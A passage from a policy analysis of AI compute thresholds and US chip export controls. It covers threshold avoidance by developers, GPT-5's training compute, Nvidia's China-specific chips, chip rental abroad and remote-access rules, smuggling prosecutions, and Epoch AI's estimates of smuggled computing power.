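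Two of the principles create exemptions. Developers would not have to count the compute behind models and data that others have made freely available, since nobody could reliably trace it. A developer could exploit this by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute behind a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months. Work that only reduces risks to society would also be exempt, to avoid penalising safety measures. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others could audit, because much research improves both safety and capability.

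Counting all the compute used to develop a model would give a much larger total than counting only its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of R&D compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If all of OpenAI's research compute were attributed to its released models, their cost would rise about tenfold. The number of operations would probably rise by less, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. A regulator that switched to the full count without raising the threshold would still start to cover models whose final runs were well below it. Much of the research also serves several models, so officials would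 need a rule for dividing it, and developers would have a reason to assign as much as possible to models already above the threshold.

### Looking for models just below the line

If many developers were actually avoiding the EU threshold, there should be few models just above 10²⁵ FLOP and a cluster just below it, as the notch model predicts. In mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed to be above the threshold, and gave numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of them. Every band in the table except the last spans a factor of about 1.4.

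| Estimated training compute, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 6 |
| 1.4 to 2.0 | 3 |
| 2.0 to 2.8 | 4 |
| 2.8 to 4.0 | 6 |
| 4.0 to 5.6 | 3 |
| 5.6 to 8.0 | 1 |
| Above 8.0 | 2 |

There is no gap just above the compute threshold. The lowest band above it holds as many models as any other, and all six of its models used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, so their developers would have needed the smallest cuts in compute to stay below the threshold.

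However, the data are too coarse to settle the matter. Where developers published too little, Epoch inferred the training compute from a model's test results. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 0.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly placed it above the threshold. Epoch had precise information for only three of the six models in the lowest band. For another, Inflection-2.5, Epoch calculated 0.84 × 10²⁵ but raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much.

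A list of models above the threshold also cannot show whether others cluster just below it. Epoch identified 22 more models that were probably under 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could not rule out that they were above it. Some of their developers may have limited compute to stay below the threshold, but others may have wanted a smaller model. One known case just below the threshold is Movie Gen, a video generator that Meta reported training with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta had already trained its language model Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it was evidently willing to exceed the threshold.

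The list's timing also limits the test. It dates from about when the EU duties began to apply, so most of the decisions behind it came earlier, and the Commission could not fine anyone until a year later. The list is more useful as a baseline. If the lowest band emptied in later years while the bands above it stayed full, that would be much better evidence of avoidance than any single count.

Epoch, Pistillo and Villalobos, Ord, and Casper and colleagues document no case in which a developer deliberately trained below a threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. It is still a prediction that developers will do this. The lack of a known case is weak evidence against the prediction, since a company has little reason to announce such a decision and outsiders rarely see its training plans. Rahman calculates that a developer could also break the rules by secretly training above the thresholds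 across many small sites, but at a steeply rising cost.

### The case of GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looks from the outside as if OpenAI kept it under a compute threshold. Rahman cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two-thirds of the threshold California later set. Each earlier generation of GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

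Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decrease without mentioning regulation. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stage in which they refine a model after the main run. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

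OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had. Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had seen GPT-4.5's weakness at programming as "a big disaster". OpenAI could respond faster with a smaller model and more post-training.

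Epoch worked only from public information, so its silence about regulation does not prove that regulation played no part. The dates are better evidence that it played none. The federal reporting rule had lapsed in January 2025, and California did not enact SB 53 until late September, after GPT-5's release. A federal export rule announced in January 2025 would have restricted transferring models above 10²⁶ FLOP abroad, but the Commerce Department abandoned it in May. OpenAI might have planned for a future law, but when it released GPT-5 it had no American threshold to stay under. It gained nothing in Europe either, because GPT-5's estimated training compute is more than six times the EU threshold.

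The estimate for GPT-5 is also uncertain. Epoch's list from mid-2025 put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly below the later figure for GPT-5, yet by September Epoch considered it very likely that GPT-4.5 had used more compute than GPT-5. If the figure for GPT-5 is too low by a factor of 1.6, the model was above 10²⁶. Later models offer another test of the explanation, because a company avoiding 10²⁶ would keep them below it too. Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training.

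On this evidence, OpenAI would probably have made the same choice about GPT-5 without any threshold, so it is not a case of strategic adaptation. GPT-5 still weakens the case for thresholds. Heim's argument that compute is hard to game assumes that methods stay the same, but they changed within about a year. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, probably with less training compute. Any developer that wants to stay under a threshold can now use the same methods.

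### Thresholds that catch too many models

A fixed threshold also catches more models each year as developers buy more computing power. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none known to be above 10²⁶. Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, was the first to pass 10²⁶ in Epoch's data.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip performance and the length of runs. It then used the historical distribution of model sizes to estimate how many other notable models would exceed each threshold. The median projection for models above 10²⁶ FLOP was about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 under pessimistic assumptions about investment and the number of developers, and 528 under optimistic ones.

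*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of large models by dividing the total computing available for AI among models of different sizes. It projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. Both forecasts draw on Epoch's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so the counts may be too low for a threshold far below the frontier. However, some models above the EU threshold would fall outside EU law, such as those offered only in China.

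Both forecasts also leave out how developers respond to the rules. Kumar and Manning say that regulation could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, in which case the forecast counts would be too high. But growth in training compute makes avoidance harder for the leading developers. Epoch put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 46 times the EU threshold, and a developer at that level would have to give up most of its training compute to get below the threshold. Increasingly, only developers of smaller models can realistically choose to stay under it.

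If the Commission raised the threshold, it would have fewer models to supervise, but some of those it stopped supervising would be more capable than the models the original threshold first covered. Epoch cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After two years, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using 4% to 30% as much compute. Even a fixed threshold can thus miss models as capable as those it first covered, while the number of models it covers grows.

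Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But a developer planning a run could no longer be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished. If a competitor completed a much larger run in the meantime, the threshold would rise, and a model the developer had expected to be covered could fall below it without any change in its capabilities.

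## Lawful ways around chip export controls

Chip designers also respond to thresholds, and their response is easier to document than developers' because a company has to advertise a chip to sell it. The US Commerce Department has revised its limits on chips for China several times since October 2022. Each version applied to only some properties of a chip, and Nvidia twice designed new products for China around the limits.

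The relevant properties are processing power (on the 2022 rule's scale), link speed and memory bandwidth. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and memory bandwidth is how fast it reads from its own memory. Training a large model takes a lot of processing power and fast links, since thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging results. A trained model generates its answer one small piece at a time and reads a large amount of data from memory for each piece, so memory bandwidth often determines how fast it responds.

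These are the approximate values in Nvidia's published specifications, for the fastest version of each chip:

| Chip | Processing power, on the rule's scale | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |
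| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

### From the A800 to the H20

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered only chips that reached both the link-speed limit and 4,800 in processing power, so a chip with slow enough links was exempt however powerful it was. The A800 escaped the rule only because its links were slower. Nvidia made the H800 in the same way, cutting the link speed of the newer H100 from 900 to 400 and leaving its processing power at more than three times the limit. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so slower links did not stop a Chinese developer from training a competitive model, though they probably made the work harder.

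On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped link speed from the test. Any chip with a processing power of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which caught both the A800 and the H800. A chip with a processing power of at least 1,600 also needed one if its performance density (processing power divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. Without this second limit, a designer could have sold several small chips, each below 4,800, to do the work of one large one. Lighter requirements applied to a lower band, starting at 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6 and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

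Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the new limits. Its processing power is 2,368, about 1% under the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered a chip of its power. To comply, Nvidia had to give up 85% of the H100's processing power, so the 2023 rule reduced the performance available to Chinese buyers much more than the 2022 rule had. The 2023 rule did not limit link speed or memory bandwidth. The H20 has the full link speed of the H100 and about a fifth more memory bandwidth, so it runs finished models well even though it is weak for training.

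China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch estimates that these chips have the combined computing capacity of about 220,000 H100s. It also estimates that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or produced chips with the capacity of roughly 1.2 million H100s, so the H20s accounted for a little under a fifth of that total.

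Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their processing power in 8-bit operations, which makes an H20 equal to only 0.15 of an H100. The 220,000 H100-equivalents therefore correspond to about 1.5 million H20s, at roughly $12,000 each. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips would equal about 1.75 million H100s. The lower figure is the better guide to how much training China could do with them, but it considerably understates their usefulness for running finished models.

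In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The department's 2023 rule had limited neither memory bandwidth nor link speed. The department lifted the restriction on the H20 in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese buyers the H200, which has almost seven times the processing power of the H20. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the decision followed intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

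A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with processing power below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It set no limit on link speed. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, while AMD's comparable MI325X is only just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia designed chips to fit the government's limits in 2022 and 2023, but this time the government seems to have set the limits to fit chips already on sale. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that the United States also required a 25% cut of the revenue.

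Because the technical limits were so high, the main constraint became the number of chips the government would license. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to congressional data reported in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and each MI325X as slightly more, so the approved chips had at least four times the computing capacity of all the H20s sold before April 2025.

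In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips each company was allowed under US licenses had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. By late November it had stopped all shipments, including those Washington had already approved.

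### Buying before a rule takes effect

Buyers can also order chips before a control exists. In August 2023, two months before the Commerce Department revised its limits, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American controls. The AI boom after ChatGPT's release would have led to large orders anyway, so we can't treat the whole sum as stockpiling. About $1 billion was for A800s that Nvidia was to deliver in 2023. The other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024, too late to avoid the new limits.

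Whether buyers also hurried to get H20s before April 2025 is harder to tell, because Epoch gives only a total for the whole period.

The Commerce Department refused in 2023 to give longer notice of new controls, and it still tries to leave buyers little time. Its rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026, four days after the announcement. Shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules only if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But short notice doesn't affect chips bought years earlier. About 1.5 million H20s were already in China before the April 2025 restriction, and they stayed there.

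### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can use one that stays abroad. It can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, send its data and programs over the internet, and get the results back the same way, including any model it has trained. The chips could sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

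American law left Chinese companies room to rent advanced chips because export controls apply to goods, software and technology sent to a user. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that a company supplying computing capacity does not send any of these. In October 2023 the bureau began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. This covered a Chinese company that bought chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the wording left unclear whether the rule also covered a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese one. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described renting as generally permitted, subject to sanctions lists and restrictions on particular uses.

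The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and took 18 months to replace it. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* links this gap to the spread of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where operators could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

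Few cases of renting are public in detail. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of language models, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The government he spoke for restricted such arrangements a few months later. A larger case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely, according to the Associated Press. In a report that Epoch quotes, Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 AI chips at Megaspeed's sites, but the count does not show how many of them Chinese customers used. The American authorities have also investigated whether Megaspeed diverted other chips into China, which would be evasion.

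The total volume of computing obtained in these ways is unknown. Epoch's estimate of smuggled computing leaves out rented capacity, and other evidence is indirect. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls took effect, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A billing address does not show where a chip went or who used it. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

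The bureau refused licence applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a secondhand German summary. If the figure is right, the two companies wanted more chips for Southeast Asia than the bureau had approved for all Chinese buyers together. The refusals would also show how differently the law treated owning and renting, since the companies could still rent time on the same kind of chips in the same countries.

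### Bills and rules on remote access

Congress has considered closing the remote-access route by law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Bureau of Industry and Security most of its powers, to cover remote access to controlled items. The bureau could then require licences for remote access and impose penalties, as it already does for exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

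The Senate had still not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. In early December, several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

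The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security acted without waiting for Congress. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply a large volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case. Operators that were already supplying such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

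The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this licence if they meet reporting requirements, but they still need the separate licence for renting to Chinese customers above the limit.

That limit is 12 million on the processing-power scale, added up over all the chips that the covered companies can use at one data centre. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s and attributes the calculation to TechCrunch. At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule limits how much capacity Chinese customers can use at once but not how long they can use it, though 13 months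 is a long time for a developer in a hurry.

A Chinese company could also stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several data centres. The bureau has partly anticipated this by counting "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole, as a single site. Chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly, so spreading a training run over several sites would probably make those sites linked. Separate sites would be more useful for small experiments and for running finished models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) already advises operators with several sites to consider whether the bureau would count them together, and whether to separate the computing they do for Chinese customers.

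Nvidia had set a looser limit of its own, telling buyers it would not sell to anyone who rented more than 50% of their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent out 5,000 under that policy, but only about 750 without a licence under the new rule.

The bureau now maintains that exporters already needed a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". If the bureau is right, some arrangements that companies thought were lawful avoidance broke the rules, although unknowing breaches would not count as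 evasion in the sense used here.

The new rule may also be open to challenge. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the additional power. WilmerHale is therefore unsure whether existing law authorizes every part of the rule.

### Whether renting defeats the control

Supporters of the bills see renting chips as a way to defeat the export controls. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, objected that China could "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy". FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls renting a dangerous loophole. This argument is strong if the controls are meant to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI, because a model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained on the same chips in Shenzhen, and its developer can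 copy it to China after training.

Renting arguably also preserves part of the control, because the chips stay outside China's jurisdiction. Their owners have to obey local law and usually want to keep buying American hardware, so governments can still cut off the Chinese customer, whereas Washington cannot recall an H20 from a Chinese data centre. For example, under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can require new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The operator also knows who its customers are and how much computing they buy, and a government can demand those records.

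The power to cut off access to rented chips is less useful against a company that trains models on them than against one that runs models on them. A company running models needs the chips every day and would be affected at once, while a company training models would keep those it had already finished and lose only the ability to train new ones there. Chinese developers had years to train models on rented chips before the United States restricted the practice.

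The threat to operators has limits too. An operator that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious penalty for a company that plans to expand with American chips, but a milder one for a company that already has all it needs. If a court found that the bureau had exceeded its authority, the chips would still be outside China, but Washington might need a new statute to cut off the companies renting them.

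## Chip smuggling and how its size is estimated

A Chinese company that wants advanced chips on its own premises cannot get them by renting. Unless the US government has licensed the sale, someone has to break American law to supply them. Reselling the chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI points out, so the crime is in the export, and American court cases are the best evidence of it. These cases prove that smuggling happens, but they cannot be used to measure how much goes undetected.

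### The court cases

The best-proven smuggling case is Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation that prosecutors made public in December 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The local US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors also announced charges against two other men, which were unproven at the time.

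The $160 million includes failed attempts to get chips to China. The US attorney said officers had seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and stopped about $100 million more from going overseas. Epoch counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China. At $25,000 each, the average price in another of Epoch's cases, they would have cost about $44 million.

A much larger case is only partly proven. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers, the machines that house AI chips, to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Fortune (2026) reported that Super Micro is not a defendant.

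The allegations centre on a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the company's total purchases, allegedly went to China. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, but they give no total.

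In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China or prove the case against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The article also reports that the servers went to Alibaba, but Alibaba denies receiving them. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven.

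Smaller cases have followed. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three more people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand, according to *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a notice from MCAC, Maryland's state intelligence centre. On 1 October, the owner of a Californian computer company appeared in court accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Taiwan had indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

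### Megaspeed and the trade records

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, would be the second-largest known case if the suspicions about it proved correct. According to reporting Epoch quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, about 50,000 more than Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. The uncounted chips may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites the count did not cover.

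Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports, and has since hired an American law firm to carry out a full census of its chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a register of parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

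Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that a former director of Megaspeed had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for playing down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched public records for evidence of smuggled chips. Chinese government records show that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Asian trade data show 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

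The 50 shipments are worth less than 3% as much as the servers in the Super Micro-linked case that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of 2025. If those allegations are even roughly right, trade records miss nearly all of the smuggled volume. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its totals are almost certainly too low. Its evidence is more useful for showing that the buyers include public institutions, most of them with ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

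Nvidia has played the problem down. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and said that one Nvidia system weighed almost two tons. Prosecutors allege that smugglers had just sent complete servers worth $510 million to China. Hsu and Sun have since admitted to smuggling Nvidia's chips, so a blanket denial is no longer credible, though Nvidia is not charged in either case and Huang may not have known of either scheme. In November 2026, when Nvidia was examining Huang's ties to the former Megaspeed director, it made the narrower claim that it had "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets had been compromised.

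### Epoch's two models

Epoch's April 2026 estimate combines two calculations of the scale of chip smuggling. One starts with chips that left the lawful supply chain, and the other starts with chips on sale in China.

For the diversion model, Epoch compiled a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves six chips that passed through a college student, and the largest, linked to Super Micro, involves about 80,000. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, the Super Micro-linked case and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that capacity.

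Epoch then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have arrived. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro-linked case went to China. For Megaspeed, it allows anything from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It reduces the total further by assuming that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate. Finally, Epoch divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing that journalists or the authorities have found. Its central value for that rate is 25%, which multiplies the reduced total by four.

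The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 vendors for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, and raises its total to include the other 18%. For example, 75 vendors selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000 chips a year, and dividing by 0.82 would give a total of about 183,000.

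Epoch uses ranges for the uncertain numbers rather than single values like these. It runs a simulation many times, drawing each number at random from its range, and reports the spread of the results.

| Model | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

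The combined median would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had at the end of 2025. It is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch gives the diversion model more weight, because Epoch averages a draw from one model with a draw from the other. Both models occasionally produce very high values, which raise an average more than low values reduce it.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a low draw from one model often offsets a high draw from the other. That is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent. They may not be, because five cases appear in both lists and Epoch can't tell how many of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 came from the Super Micro-linked scheme. The combined interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

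### How the detection rate changes the answer

A rough version of the diversion model shows how much depends on the detection rate. If we take the middle of Epoch's range for the Super Micro-linked case and for Megaspeed, and accept the smaller cases in full, the 282,000 H100-equivalents fall to about 190,000. At 80% accuracy, about 150,000 remain. The estimated total is then

total smuggled = 150,000 / detection rate

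The last column of the table adds the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had imported legally or produced itself.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 56% |
| 25% | 600,000 | 33% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 20% |
| 80% | about 190,000 | 14% |

The same evidence could thus mean that smuggling supplied most of China's computing power or about a seventh of it. Most of the difference comes from the low detection rates, where a small change in the rate has a large effect on the estimate. Raising the assumed rate from 10% to 20% would lower the estimate by 750,000, while raising it from 70% to 80% would lower it by less than 30,000.

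Epoch acknowledges that the evidence isn't strong enough to settle on a value between 10% and 80% with confidence, though a note to its report gives the range as 10% to 60%. It based the central value partly on estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Tax authorities can measure what they miss by auditing a random sample of returns. Nobody has done this for chip shipments, so Epoch's figure can't be checked in the same way.

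Epoch expects a higher detection rate than in some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender usually also learn about earlier shipments that they were too late to stop. But this takes time. The $300 million case that reached court in October 2026 concerned shipments from 2023 and 2024 and was not on Epoch's list in April. The detection rate for any year will therefore keep rising as investigators uncover old cases.

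The rate also has to describe the share of smuggled computing power that investigators find, which may differ from the share of schemes they find. A buyer of $2.5 billion worth of servers attracts more attention than one who orders a few dozen chips. If investigators have found most of the large schemes, they may know about most of the volume even if they have missed hundreds of small dealers. A rate of 25% would mean that three undiscovered chips entered China for every one in the known cases, and small dealers alone would have trouble moving that many.

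Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any error in the known cases. At a 25% detection rate, the rough estimate would be about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips had reached China and about 790,000 if all of them had, a difference of more than half of Epoch's median.

### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, took their figure as his starting point and added an estimate for 2025. In Epoch's comparison, the medians and 90% intervals are as follows, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

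| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13 to 599) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312 (176 to 565) | 452 (194 to 1,300) |
| Epoch | 159 (64 to 419) | 480 (189 to 1,289) | 663 (294 to 1,593) |

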